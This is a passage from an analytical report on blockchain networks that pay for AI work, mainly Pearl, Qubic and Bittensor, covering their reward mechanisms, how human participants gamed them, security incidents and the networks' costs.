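In theory, the extra work shrinks towards zero as a share of the total as the matrices grow, but it is noticeable at the sizes used in practice. In a later paper of the same title, Komargodski and Weinstein (2026) timed their method on five layers from the Llama 70B and DeepSeek-V3 language models. It was 7.8% to 34.3% slower than cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library. Compared with vLLM, a popular program for running language models, it ranged from 32.3% faster to 22.2% slower. The method handles only whole numbers, which suits some inference. Extending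 it to the floating-point numbers that most training uses remains an open problem.

### Pearl pays for random numbers

Pearl is a live blockchain based on this method. Its mainnet launched on April 27, 2026, according to Philpot (2026), a writer for the mining-data site Hashrate Index. Basis Desk's *Pearl Unveils AI Proof-of-Useful-Work Blockchain* (2026) describes Pearl as a modified version of Bitcoin. Weinstein co-founded the company behind Pearl and is its chief executive.

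In May 2026, Together AI, a large cloud provider, announced a partnership with Pearl (Together AI, 2026). It offered one language model at a discount of more than 25%, "offset by the future value of crypto emissions". It also said that Pearl would let AI computing produce coins "at no additional cost", a claim that is hard to reconcile with the slowdowns that Pearl's own inventors measured.

Graphics card owners rushed to mine the AI compute cryptocurrency Pearl. Tom's Hardware's *New AI compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026) cited mining revenue of about $33.80 a day for an RTX 5090, a top gaming card, though returns were already falling fast.

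*The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) estimated that the network soon had the computing power of 320,000 RTX 3090 cards and drew 112 megawatts. The network was issuing about 2.1 million coins a day, worth $1.6 million at June's price of 76 cents.

Pearl's software confirms that a miner multiplied the matrices correctly, but it cannot check whether the matrices came from AI work. Basu wrote a mining program that used random numbers and ran no AI model, and AlphaPool, a group of miners who share rewards, accepted 44 of its results. The method's inventors had said from the start that miners choose their own inputs. They present it as a strength that multiplying two matrices full of zeros is as hard as multiplying any others. That property makes the puzzle secure, but it also means that miners gain nothing by using real data.

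Basu examined 8,012 machines run by ordinary miners in AlphaPool, which had about 21% of the network's computing power, and judged that all of them could have run AI models. But the most popular mining program contained no recognisable text from any AI software. It also used only 2.7 to 3.7 gigabytes of a graphics card's memory, far less than a large model would need.

Without a paying customer, miners also earn more by using random numbers than by running a model. Basu estimates that running a model alongside the mining would cut a card's mining output by 10% to 30%. An RTX 3090 earned about 20 cents an hour, so its owner would lose 2 to 6 cents an hour. A paying customer could easily make up for that, but the owner has to find one first.

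Basu concludes that the network produced "zero useful AI computation". That goes a little beyond the evidence, which covers one pool and a program whose makers could have disguised its text. Together AI's discounted model may also be an exception. Basu treats it as ordinary inference subsidized by coin sales, but Weinstein said in Together AI's announcement that the coins were being generated in parallel with the model's output. If so, some useful mining took place, though it would have been a small part of a network this size.

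Pearl probably made computing more expensive for other people, too. On the rental site vast.ai, prices for cheaper cards rose 38% and the share of cards in use went from 57% to 94%. Prices for data centre cards, which few miners used, rose 15%. Basu attributes the difference of 23 percentage points to Pearl and puts the cost to vast.ai's customers at about $600,000 a year. That estimate is shaky because Basu counts changes from March onwards as effects of Pearl's launch, which Philpot dates several weeks later. The link to mining is clearer after May 15, when AlphaPool's program came out. The typical price of an RTX 3090 had been flat for six months, then rose 90% in two weeks.

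Pearl's developers plan to add contracts under which miners would multiply matrices that paying customers supply. That would bring back the problem of who submits the tasks, since a miner could pose as its own customer.

### Qubic turns to Monero

Qubic has tried for longer to make mining useful for AI. Its founder, Sergey Ivancheglo, previously co-founded the cryptocurrency IOTA. Qubic's miners search for small neural networks that score above a threshold on a task the software sets. The project presents this search as a step towards a general AI called Aigarth.

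A group of 676 operators, which Qubic calls computors, votes on transactions, and miners' search results help determine who holds those positions each week. The search therefore doesn't have to secure the ledger through a lottery for every block, as Bitcoin's puzzle does. Qubic still hasn't shown that the search produces anything useful, and no Aigarth model has been widely used outside the project.

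In 2025 Qubic began using its miners' processors part of the time to mine Monero, a privacy-focused cryptocurrency whose mining puzzle is designed for ordinary processors. Qubic sold the Monero and used the money to buy and destroy its own tokens, which supported their price and therefore its miners' pay. In August it announced that it controlled more than half of Monero's mining power. Outside researchers disputed this, but Qubic's miners had enough to replace six recent Monero blocks with their own that month. In September they replaced 18, which cancelled more than 100 transactions.

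Qubic had recruited machines for AI but used them to solve Monero's mining puzzles. This made commercial sense because Monero had buyers outside the project.

### Usefulness does not buy security

*SoK: Is Proof-of-Useful-Work Really Useful?* (Dikshit, Emami et al., 2025) surveyed more than 50 designs and found the same shortcomings repeatedly. Its main conclusion is that the value of the useful work adds nothing to a network's security budget, which is roughly the amount an attacker would have to lose to overpower the network.

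As a simplified example, suppose a network pays its miners $1 million a day in new coins. If the work has no other value, miners keep joining until they spend about $1 million a day in total, and an attacker has to spend the same to match them. Now suppose miners can sell their results for 90% of what the computing costs. They will keep joining until they spend $10 million a day, because they get $9 million back from customers. An attacker must also spend $10 million but can sell results too, so still loses only $1 million. The network uses ten times as much computing as before but is no safer.

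That outcome may not be bad if customers really wanted $9 million of work a day, because the new coins then pay a tenth of the bill for something useful, much as Together AI used Pearl's coins to lower its price. Without customers, miners are back to spending $1 million a day on work that nobody wants. The example also assumes that an attacker can find customers as easily as honest miners can.

A network can avoid many of these difficulties by securing its ledger another way and paying for AI work separately. The tasks then don't have to serve as a lottery for choosing who adds the next block, but the network still needs a way to check the quality of the work.

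## Bittensor's first design and how participants exploited it

Jacob Steeves and Ala Shaabana founded Bittensor in 2019. It pays for AI work separately from the work of securing its ledger. Its token, TAO, copies Bitcoin's cap of 21 million and its periodic halving of new supply. In April 2025 the TAO in circulation was worth about $2.1 billion, which made Bittensor the largest decentralized AI project by market value, according to *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025).

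### Models that grade one another

The founding paper, *BitTensor* (Rao, Steeves and colleagues, 2020), begins by objecting that benchmarks test narrow skills and reward only the top scorer, so a small or older model with useful knowledge earns nothing. Rao and colleagues wanted a market in which models would set each other's prices.

In Bittensor's first design, each participant, or peer, would run its own model on its own data. It would send examples to other peers' models and feed their outputs into its own. As it kept training, it would learn whose outputs reduced its errors. Ideally, a peer's score would be how much worse everyone else's results would get if it were removed. Calculating this exactly takes too much computation, so peers would use a rougher measure, such as how heavily their own models relied on each of the other peers.

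Peers would publish these scores on the ledger. The network would weight each score by the scorer's stake, add up the results and hand out new tokens in proportion to the totals. A peer that others found useful would gain money and influence.

Rao and colleagues recognized from the start that participants could give dishonest scores, because nobody can check a score without access to the scorer's model, which is not on the ledger. They expected most participants, if not all, to pick scores that raised their own rank. A group of peers, which they called a cabal, could also give each other top scores and collect tokens without contributing anything.

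Their remedy multiplies each peer's rank by a measure of trust, which rises steeply once the holders of more than half the stake are connected to that peer. They simulated an honest group with 51% of the stake against a cabal with 49%. The cabal's share fell to 41% after 11 rounds and to about 0.01% after 100. But the calculation doesn't depend on which side is honest, so if the cabal had started with 51%, the honest group's share would have shrunk just as quickly.

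*PoGO* (2025) is a later design for a blockchain that runs on training work. To avoid this weakness, it requires each block to come with evidence that a miner has lowered a model's error on a known dataset, so a miner's pay doesn't depend on how other participants rate it.

Mutual grading also had practical problems. The models depended on each other's outputs, so they all had to stay online, and Rao and colleagues expected bandwidth to become a major bottleneck. Anyone who wanted a model to use outside Bittensor would first have had to train one to imitate the network. *Incentivizing Intelligence*, a 2022 workshop paper by Hu, Dawn and Shaabana, still presented the original idea. By late 2023, Bittensor had split into subnets, where miners do the work and validators grade it.

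### Subnets and their judges

A subnet is a separate market with its own miners and validators. Its creator decides what the miners must do and how the validators should test and score them. The work and testing happen off the blockchain, which receives only the scores, so the same system can pay for translation, file storage or model training.

About every 72 minutes, the blockchain combines the scores and issues TAO. Miners get 41%, validators get 41% and the subnet's owner gets 18%. People who hold TAO but don't want to run a validator can delegate their stake to one and share its earnings. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how much of the network's total emission went to each subnet, and a subnet could receive TAO even if nobody outside the network wanted its output.

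*Yuma Consensus*, Bittensor's account of how it combines scores, contrasts the network with others such as Golem, where another computer can check a result by repeating the work. On Bittensor, two honest validators can disagree about which of two summaries is better, so a validator who overrates a friend's work can present the inflated score as a difference of opinion.

### How Yuma Consensus turns scores into pay

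Suppose a subnet has three validators, Ana, Ben and Cara, who each divide one point between two miners, X and Y. Ana and Ben each give most of their point to X, and Cara gives all of hers to Y.

| Validator | Share of stake | Score for X | Score for Y | Score for Y after clipping | Share of validators' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 56.8% |
| Ben | 30% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 34.1% |
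| Cara | 20% | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 9.1% |

The calculation goes as follows:

1. For each miner, the blockchain finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support. For Y that is 0.4, because Ben and Cara both gave at least that much and hold half the stake between them. For X it is 0.7, because Ana holds half the stake alone.
2. It cuts every higher score down to that level, which Bittensor calls clipping. Cara's 1.0 for Y becomes 0.4, and no other score changes.
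3. It multiplies each remaining score by the validator's stake and adds up the results. X gets 0.35 + 0.18 + 0 = 0.53, and Y gets 0.15 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.35.
4. It divides the miners' pay in those proportions, about 60% to X and 40% to Y. Without clipping, Y would have received 47%.
5. It pays validators according to their stake and how much of their scores survived. Cara has 20% of the stake but gets only 9.1% of the validators' pay.

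If the subnet receives 100 TAO, the owner takes 18, X gets 24.7, Y gets 16.3 and the three validators share 41.

The validators' figures assume that everyone keeps giving the same scores. In practice, each validator builds up a bond, which is a claim on a miner's success, and each new round typically counts for only 10% of it. This rewards validators who recognize a good miner early and limits what anyone can gain from a sudden change in scores.

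Clipping works well against a small cheat. Suppose Cara, a validator, secretly owns the miner Y. If she scored as Ben does, Y would earn 14.4 TAO and she would earn 8.2 TAO as a validator. Giving Y full marks raises its earnings to 16.3 TAO but cuts her validator earnings to 3.7 TAO, leaving her about 2.5 TAO worse off overall.

Clipping does not stop Ana from inflating a score. Suppose Cara now scores honestly and Ana secretly owns X. If Ana gives X full marks, the blockchain doesn't clip the score, because her half of the stake is enough to support it. X's pay rises from 26.7 to 32.8 TAO, and Ana still earns 20.5 TAO as a validator.

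Bittensor acknowledges that its guarantees hold only if honest validators have most of the stake. Even then, honest disagreement among validators makes favouritism easier to hide. In simulations with 512 participants, honest validators started with 60% of the stake. To keep that share, the honest side needed to supply 60% of the useful work when validators' scores didn't vary, and 73% when the scores typically varied by 40% around their average.

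### Validators who copied the answers

Testing miners properly takes computing power and a lot of programming, but every validator's scores used to be public as soon as they reached the blockchain. A validator could skip the tests and republish other validators' scores. Opentensor, the foundation that developed the network, reported in *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) that some validators were doing this and earning at least as much as honest ones. The network was paying out millions of dollars a month at the time.

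Copiers could earn more than honest validators because the rules reward agreement with the consensus, and any honest validator will differ from it on some miners. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large copiers calculated the score that Yuma Consensus was about to give each miner and submitted it. Their returns per TAO were higher than those of any single honest validator, which also made them attractive to delegators.

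Some validators had a more sympathetic reason to copy. Taostats' *Weight Copying* explains that miners on certain subnets ignored requests from validators with little stake. A newcomer needed more stake to test those miners, but needed good returns to attract it. Copying other validators' weights let the newcomer score miners without testing them and earn the returns that would attract stake.

As more validators copy, the consensus rests on fewer independent judgements. Mentat Minds' *Weight Copying in Bittensor* points out that one working validator with unusual scores can then sway the result much more easily. The essay also argues against shaming the copiers, because an open network should make bad behaviour unprofitable instead of relying on opinions about who is honest. That seems right, especially since the rules rewarded copying.

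Opentensor responded by delaying publication of the scores. As in DLBC's training contests, a validator first publishes only a hash of its scores and reveals the scores later. The validator hashes a random number along with the scores, because otherwise identical scores would always produce the same hash, and a copier could recognize a set it had seen before.

When scores are published after a delay, copiers have only old scores to work from, which hurts them if the miners' rankings have since changed. *Solving the Free-Rider Problem in Bittensor* (Liu, Yu and Steeves, 2024) tested this by adding a simulated copier with 5% of the stake to about two days of past data. Delays cut the copier's earnings, relative to the typical validator's, by 0% to 11%, depending on the subnet.

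That is a modest penalty for doing no work. In Opentensor's fuller account of the simulation, the copier's earnings fell below the typical validator's on 20 of 30 subnets, but never did on the other 10, even with delays of nearly a day. Its earnings did not fall far enough on any subnet to make quitting worthwhile. A validator keeps 18% of its delegators' earnings by default, so a copier would earn more by closing down and delegating its own stake only if it earned less than 82% of the typical return.

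Longer delays also leave new miners less time to prove themselves before the network can remove them, because their scores arrive later.

In December 2024 Bittensor introduced a version that encrypts the scores and reveals them automatically (Taostats, *Commit Reveal 3.0*). Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) set out a companion scheme to penalize validators who merely react to others. TrustedStake, which manages customers' TAO and has an interest in reassuring those customers, later called the copiers' advantage "negligible", according to TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*. Bittensor still warned in August 2026 that "nothing can prevent weight copying" if a subnet's rankings barely change.

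### Who held the votes

Collusion between a validator and a miner is much harder to prove than copying, which leaves matching scores. The public evidence of collusion consists mostly of warnings and countermeasures. Opentensor suggested adding occasional tests with known answers to catch validators, miners and subnet owners who were working together, but it left the idea for future work. Blockchain records do show how few wallets it would have taken to control a subnet.

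Lui and Sun analysed 6.66 million daily records from 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets, covering March 2023 to February 12, 2025. On the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. On more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake, which put those wallets in Ana's position.

Both authors work for FLock.io, a rival decentralized AI project, so their choice of measures deserves some scrutiny. The 90% figure counts miners' wallets as well as validators', and miners need very little stake. Among validators alone, the richest 1% of wallets held a median of 66%. A validator's wallet may also hold stake delegated by many people. However, one person can own several wallets, so control could be even more concentrated than the figures suggest. Even with these caveats, stake was concentrated enough that relying on an honest majority was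 risky.

Lui and Sun also found that miners' pay correlated only weakly with their performance (0.10 to 0.30, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and more strongly with their stake (0.50 to 0.80). They conclude that the network was rewarding wealth more than quality.

The data don't support that conclusion very well. Lui and Sun measured a miner's performance by its "trust", which reflects how much validators agree about the miner. Bittensor defines it as the share of a miner's total score that remains after clipping. In the example above, X has a trust of 100% and Y has 74%. A terrible miner whom every validator scores at 0.01 also has a trust of 100% but earns almost nothing. Trust would therefore predict pay poorly even if validators judged quality perfectly.

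Another reason to doubt the link between miners' stake and pay is that Lui and Sun's formulas for a miner's pay include the validators' stake but not the miner's. Perhaps successful miners left their earnings in the network, so high pay led to high stake rather than the reverse. For validators, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.95, as expected when the rules pay them in proportion to stake.

To make takeovers harder, Lui and Sun propose counting each wallet's stake only up to the 88th percentile. In their data, this raises the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1% or 2% to about 20%. A large holder could get around the limit with a Sybil attack, by splitting the stake among many wallets. Their data also ends the day before Bittensor introduced subnet tokens and changed how it divides emission.

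### A model from a supercomputer

The best-known early model with Bittensor's name on it was BTLM-3B, short for Bittensor Language Model, a three-billion-parameter model that Opentensor and the chip company Cerebras released in 2023. Cerebras trained it on its Condor Galaxy 1 supercomputer, without Bittensor's miners. It was a good small model for its time, but it isn't evidence either way on whether a network of strangers can train one.

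### The pretraining contest on subnet 9

Subnet 9 started in November 2023 and paid strangers to train language models. Each miner trained a complete model alone and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Macrocosmos, the company that ran the subnet, and its partners describe the contest in *LLM pretraining* (2024).

Validators downloaded the models and tested how well they predicted random passages from a huge public collection of web text. Because the passages were random, miners couldn't memorize the test. Validators compared the models in pairs on each batch of text, and the model with the most wins received about 96% of the miners' reward. They also rejected models that produced repetitive text.

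Since every model was public, the easiest way to compete was to download the leading model, change it slightly and upload it again. To prevent this, the rules required a newer model to beat an older one by at least 0.5% to win a comparison. Miners could still build on the leading model, which Macrocosmos encouraged, as long as they improved it by that margin.

The 0.5% rule created a new problem because a miner whose model was already winning had no reason to publish a much better one. The miner could keep several improved models in reserve and release the next one only when a competitor took the lead. Macrocosmos called this a design flaw. In August 2024 it began a parallel contest with a 0.1% margin, and it planned a margin that would shrink over time.

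Miners could also stop rivals from building on their models by making some parameters extremely small, or by enlarging others that rarely affect the output. The model would still predict text about as well as before, but anyone who tried to train it further would make little progress or ruin it. Macrocosmos knew of both tricks and was looking for models that used them.

Most of all, miners trained for the test. At first the validators drew their passages from a dataset called Falcon RefinedWeb. Macrocosmos later decided that its quality was holding the models back and switched to FineWeb-Edu. The results, which it reports as perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better), show the effect of both choices:

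| Model | Parameters | Wikitext103 | Falcon RefinedWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 19.5 | 23.9 | 19.5 |
| Subnet 9's best small model | 769 million | 15.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 6.9 billion | 6.6 | 11.1 | 9.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.2 billion | 4.9 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Subnet 9's best large model | 6.9 billion | 7.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 |

The small model beat GPT-2 Large on all three datasets, by the widest margin on RefinedWeb, which was then the test. That was a real achievement for an open contest, although GPT-2 dates from 2019. The large model came from the period after the switch, and it beat Falcon-7B only on FineWeb-Edu, the new test. Macrocosmos nevertheless concluded that it matched Falcon-7B "across every benchmark test". Mistral 7B, released in 2023, was better on everything. (These comparisons are approximate, because perplexity depends on how a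 model divides text into text tokens, and Falcon-7B had the advantage of having trained on RefinedWeb.)

Macrocosmos estimates that miners had earned about $5 million by August 2024. If that was the usual 41% of the subnet's emission, the whole contest cost TAO holders about $12 million. Macrocosmos notes that Meta used 1.46 million hours on Nvidia H100 cards to train Llama 3.1 8B. At an assumed $3 an hour, training that stronger model would have cost $4.4 million. The comparison is rough because Meta's figure leaves out salaries and failed experiments, and subnet 9's total covers contests at several model sizes. Even so, the contest looks like an expensive way to get models that were already behind the best free ones.

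It also couldn't produce a model larger than the best-equipped miner could train alone. Macrocosmos hoped that miners would eventually train one model together, which another team later achieved on subnet 3.

### The stolen wallets and the halted chain

Bittensor's most costly security failure of this period was a fake release of its software, unrelated to scoring. On May 22, 2024, someone used leaked credentials to upload it to PyPI, the main library of Python programs, according to Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024). The fake release carried the version number of a genuine one due out that day, and it copied users' private keys to a web address that closely resembled Opentensor's.

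On the evening of July 2, a thief began emptying Bittensor wallets. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) reports that about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million, were stolen. Opentensor noticed unusual transfers after 20 minutes and halted all transactions 15 minutes later. The price of TAO fell by 15%.

The thief was also moving TAO to the Ethereum blockchain through a bridge, a service that converts tokens from one chain to another. The first 3,000 TAO got through before Manifold, a company that builds on Bittensor, helped shut the bridge down. The thief couldn't tell that it had closed and sent another 10,000 TAO into it.

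Opentensor stopped the chain by putting the computers that write its blocks behind a firewall. (Bittensor also calls these computers validators, but they don't score miners.) This was a sensible response to a theft in progress, but it meant that a single foundation could stop everyone's payments. Transactions were still frozen well over a day later.

Rekt's *Bittensor* describes a loss before the July theft, of more than 28,000 TAO, worth $11.2 million, on June 1. An independent investigator suspected the two were connected. A later lawsuit put the total at about $30.3 million and accuses two former Bittensor employees and a rejected job applicant. In November 2025 a federal judge allowed wiretapping claims against them to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alleged $30 Million Bittensor Thieves Must Face Wiretap Claims* (2025). The ruling did not decide whether the accusations are true.

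## Bittensor's reward market since 2025

In February 2025 a market replaced Bittensor's 64 largest validators in dividing emission among subnets. Each subnet got its own token, which people buy and sell for TAO, and the subnets with the highest token prices received the most emission. Bittensor's *Emissions* places the switch at block 4,920,351, and OAK Research's *Bittensor (TAO) and dynamic TAO (dTAO)* dates it to February 13.

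The design paper for the new market, *Dynamic TAO* by Rao, Dr. Nick and 0xcacti, says the validators' vote had been easy to abuse. Validators faced no penalty for careless or outdated votes and had too many subnets to assess properly. They could raise their own pay by voting for subnets where they worked, and a subnet's owner could offer them a share of its revenue in return for votes. The paper argues that a market would be harder to corrupt, because a cheat would have to bribe "a vast number of market participants for an extended period of time".

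### How a purchase moves the price

Anyone who wants a subnet's token buys it from a pool, which is a reserve of TAO and subnet tokens that trades automatically by a fixed rule:

TAO in the pool × subnet tokens in the pool = a constant

The price of a subnet token is the pool's TAO divided by its subnet tokens. Suppose a pool holds 10,000 TAO and 100,000 subnet tokens. The price is 0.10 TAO, and the constant is 1 billion. Someone now buys with 2,000 TAO, so the pool holds 12,000. To keep the product at 1 billion, it must hold 83,333 subnet tokens, so the buyer gets the other 16,667 at an average price of 0.12. The new price is 12,000 ÷ 83,333, or 0.144. The buyer added 20% to the pool's TAO and raised the price by 44%. (Bittensor has since adopted a slightly more complicated formula that gives nearly the same results.)

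At first, a subnet's share of new TAO was its price divided by the sum of all subnets' prices. If the other prices added up to 1.9 TAO, the purchase above would raise this subnet's share from 5% to about 7%. Bittensor was issuing 7,200 TAO a day, so the subnet's daily emission would rise from 360 TAO to 507. The increase would be gradual, because the software used a moving average of the price.

This TAO goes into the pool, along with enough new subnet tokens to leave the price unchanged. The owner, miners and validators no longer receive TAO directly, but share up to 7,200 more new subnet tokens a day. A miner who needs money for electricity sells its tokens to the pool for TAO, so emission pays for work indirectly by adding TAO to the pool.

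### Why owners bought their own tokens

An owner who takes the usual 18% gets 1,296 subnet tokens a day. These are worth about 130 TAO at a price of 0.10 TAO each, and about 187 TAO at 0.144. A purchase that raises the price therefore increases the owner's pay as well as the subnet's emission.

The owner can also get the money back. The original pools charged no fee, so if nobody else trades, selling the 16,667 tokens returns the full 2,000 TAO. If emission has doubled the pool by then, which takes just over three weeks at 507 TAO a day, the same sale returns 2,182 TAO. The scheme loses money if miners and other holders sell enough to push the price down before the owner sells.

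In a small pool, a single buyer with enough TAO can move the price without persuading anybody, a possibility the argument about bribery overlooked. Own Your Mind, a commentary site whose author holds no TAO, reports that projects used their TAO reserves to inflate their tokens' prices, collected outsized emission as the prices slowly declined, and then repeated the cycle.

### Paying for inflows instead

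In November 2025 Bittensor began to reward subnets for attracting TAO instead of for having a high token price. *Net Tao Flow Algorithm* explains that a price reflects past purchases, so a subnet could keep collecting large emissions while TAO was leaving it. The new rule averaged each subnet's purchases minus its sales over time. A trade's weight halved every 30 days, and a negative average counted as zero, according to Taostats' *Tao Flow*.

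Three subnets with average flows of +300, +100 and −200 TAO would get 75%, 25% and 0% of the emission, even if the third had the highest price.

TAO Daily's *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet* describes how owners with several subnets got around this. An owner bought tokens in one subnet, collected the extra emission, sold the tokens and moved the money to the next subnet. The sale pushed the first subnet's average below zero, but any subnet below zero received nothing, no matter how far below it was. By the time the owner came back, the sale's effect on the average had faded.

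The flow rule also penalized subnets for paying their miners. Miners who sold tokens to cover their costs caused an outflow, so an owner could improve the subnet's score by destroying the miners' rewards, which Bittensor calls burning. *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026) reports that on April 16, 2026, 67 of 128 subnets were burning at least 99% of their miners' rewards and 20 were burning none. Subnets with customers could also raise their score by spending revenue on their own tokens. Chutes, which runs AI models for customers, spent all or most of its revenue this way.

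The rule also did not account for how much TAO the network was adding. In a proposed change to Bittensor's code, igoraxz (2026) gave the example of a subnet that attracts 1 TAO from buyers and receives 4 TAO in subsidy. A test on 30 days of data found 55 subnets with positive flows. In total, the subsidies exceeded what buyers put in by 362 TAO a day.

### Blocking subnets by hand

In May 2026 Bittensor started to subtract the network's own contribution from each subnet's flow (Taostats' *Tao Flow & Net Tao Flow*). Co-founder Jacob Steeves also announced that the network would cut off some subnets directly, starting on May 26. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Will Start Blocking Emissions on Bad-Actor Subnets Next Week* lists his four targets:

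- subnets that had burned all their miners' rewards for a long time and had no plan to start work
- subnets with no code, whose owners used their stake to send emission to themselves
- subnets that were dead, abandoned or had never announced what they were for
- subnets that exploited the flow rule, of which Steeves named subnet 104

Steeves presented this as a stopgap until a planned governance system let subnet owners and others make such decisions. Travis Millott, a commentator known as Tao Templar, agreed with the criteria but worried that the power to block subnets would become permanent, according to TAO Daily's *Why Tao Templar Believes Bittensor's Governance Evolution Matters*. His concern is reasonable, because Bittensor had replaced 64 voters with a market out of distrust in their judgement, and 15 months later one of its founders was deciding which subnets should get no rewards.

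### Back to prices

Bittensor's *Emission* (2026) confirms that the flow rule ended in June 2026, when the network went back to rewarding subnets with high prices but added a penalty for burning miners' rewards. The software multiplies each subnet's average price by the share of miners' rewards that the subnet did not burn, so a subnet that burns half is treated as if its price were half as high.

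The penalty covers only rewards sent to accounts that the software knows belong to the subnet's owner. An owner who posed as an independent miner (a Sybil attack) could collect the rewards and still appear to be paying for work. Bittensor leaves it to validators to catch this.

TAO Daily says that the return to prices ended the advantage of rotating money between subnets. That seems right, because a purchase and a later sale now change emission by equal and opposite amounts. But the return to prices also brought back the reward for propping up a token's price, which was one reason for dropping the first rule.

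Bittensor changed the formula again on July 27, to cut the pay of subnets that few people wanted. Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) admits that until then "a subnet nobody uses still collects a slice of every block". The new formula, called the emission gate, sets a bar at about the 32nd-ranked subnet and multiplies each subnet's share s by

s³ ÷ (s³ + b³)

where b is the share at the bar. A subnet at the bar keeps half its share, one with twice as much keeps eight ninths, and one with half as much keeps only one ninth. (The software then scales the results up so that they add to 100%.)

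The gate makes holding an idle subnet much less attractive, but makes pushing up the price of a subnet near the bar more attractive. A subnet that doubles its share from half the bar to the bar gets about nine times as much emission. Bittensor told owners that "growth near the cliff is the best-paid move on the network," and the software can't detect whether that growth comes from new supporters or from the owner's own TAO. Because the price is a moving average, an owner using their own TAO would have to keep it in the pool for weeks. It is unclear whether owners have tried this since July.

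Since October 2026, owners have also been able to choose how their subnet's rewards are divided. They can keep up to 33%, while miners must get at least 33%, according to Bittensor's *Releases* (2026).

### What emission costs

Bittensor halved its emission for the first time on December 15, 2025, when the total issued reached 10.5 million TAO. Daily emission fell from 7,200 TAO to 3,600, Fortune (2025) reported. Miners kept receiving as many subnet tokens as before, because each subnet token has its own halving schedule, but only half as much new TAO went into the pools where they sold those tokens.

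The dollar value of emission depends on the price of TAO, which was about $250 during the wallet thefts in July 2024. In spring 2026, the price climbed from $180 to $340 (*Bittensor and TAO* (2026)). It then fell 24% within hours in April, when Covenant AI, which ran three leading subnets, left the network. The later prices in this table come from Bittensor's *Root Reborn* (2026), Bevah's *Top Reasons Why Bittensor (TAO) Price is Surging Today* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Bittensor (TAO) Near $153 as Price Stays Below Four Moving Averages* (2026).

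| Date | New TAO per day | Price of TAO | Emission at that price, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 7,200 | $250 | $657 million |
| Spring 2026, low | 3,600 | $180 | $237 million |
| Spring 2026, high | 3,600 | $340 | $447 million |
| July 24, 2026 | 3,600 | $188.70 | $248 million |
| September 7, 2026 | 3,600 | $264.83 | $348 million |
| Early December 2026 (seven-day average) | 3,600 | $158 | $208 million |

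The budget nearly doubled in dollars in about six weeks that spring, then lost more than half its value by December, although the network issued the same amount of TAO every day. A miner whose pay stayed constant in TAO would have earned less than half as many dollars in December as at the spring high, with the same electricity bill. Some of these swings came from outside Bittensor. *TAO's 10.9% Slide Looks Like a Liquidity Exit* (Brooks, 2026) attributed a one-day fall of that size in November to selling across the whole cryptocurrency market.

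People who hold TAO bear most of this cost. By July 2026 Bittensor had issued 11.16 million TAO, so a year's emission would add almost 12% to the supply. Someone who held TAO without staking it would see their share of the supply shrink by about 10% over the year. Holders can get some of this back by staking on root, which doesn't require choosing a subnet. In July that earned about 6.6% a year, roughly half of what they needed to keep their share constant. People who hold subnet tokens face a second dilution, from the new tokens that pay miners, validators and owners.

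Bittensor reported miners' pay of 2,192 TAO a day in July, or about $151 million a year, and described it as payment for "useful work". The figure is based on the market price of the miners' subnet tokens, which would drop if all the miners sold at once. It also measures only what miners received, so it is weak evidence that anyone found the work useful.

### Did the market find useful subnets?

The case for the market is that 64 validators could hardly judge 128 different businesses, while an investor can study a few and profit from being right. Investors also want to see revenue. Gaspar argues that the 2025 change pushed subnets to find customers, after years in which they had little to show for hundreds of millions of dollars in annual emission. By May 2026 several were bringing in more than $1 million a year. (Gaspar owns a business that sells data about subnets and discloses that it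 would benefit from more interest in them.)

Large investors favoured subnets with something to sell. The subnet tokens most widely held among the 10,000 largest TAO holders were those of Chutes, Targon (which rents out secure computing) and Ridges (which offers AI programming agents). In 2025 DL News reported that Chutes was on track for $2.4 million in revenue over the following year and Targon for $10.4 million. Those forecasts came from Chutes and from an investor in Bittensor projects. Even if both were accurate, the two subnets' combined revenue would equal about 5% of the value of the network's annual emission at July 2026 prices.

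The case against the market is that token prices reward publicity and speculation. Most subnet tokens trade so little that their prices reflect the views of very few people. In one week in spring 2026, only nine subnets had more than 1,000 traders, and on more than a third of subnets the 20 largest holders accounted for most of the trading. Most TAO holders took no part, with 21% of TAO staked on subnets and 50% on root. Some leading subnet tokens of spring 2025 had lost 80% to 90% of their value by the end of the year, which suggests that the early prices were poor guides to which subnets deserved money.

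Bittensor does not appear to publish a count of subnets with outside customers. Its statement that 77 of 128 subnets were "live and earning" in July 2026 seems to refer to earnings from emission. The network's own revenue, about $17 million a year, doesn't show how many subnets have outside customers either, because it consists of transaction fees and the fees that owners pay to register subnets.

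Removals are a better indication of how well the market worked. Under a rule in force since September 2025, a new subnet replaces the one with the lowest average price when all 128 places are full. Subnets less than four months old are exempt. Gaspar counted only "several" removals by May 2026. Meanwhile, the weekly human review described in *Bittensor Cleans House* stopped emission to more than 50 subnets that the market had left in place. Many of them had no working code or paid no miners.

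Part of the reason is that entry was expensive. In July 2026 a place still cost about 1,300 TAO, or $245,000, and Bittensor attributed the price to the income that even an idle subnet could expect. The price kept new teams from replacing useless subnets, which continued to collect emission.

According to Bittensor's own figures, the emission gate cuts the share of emission going to the 94 subnets below its threshold from 38.4% to 12.5%, and raises the share of the top eight from 33% to 53%. At July's price, the 94 subnets' share falls from about $95 million a year to $31 million. The 38.4% figure assumes that all of them would have been eligible before the gate. The change is a clear improvement if the top eight do the most useful work, but the software still ranks subnets by token price.

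## Token markets for rented graphics cards and running models

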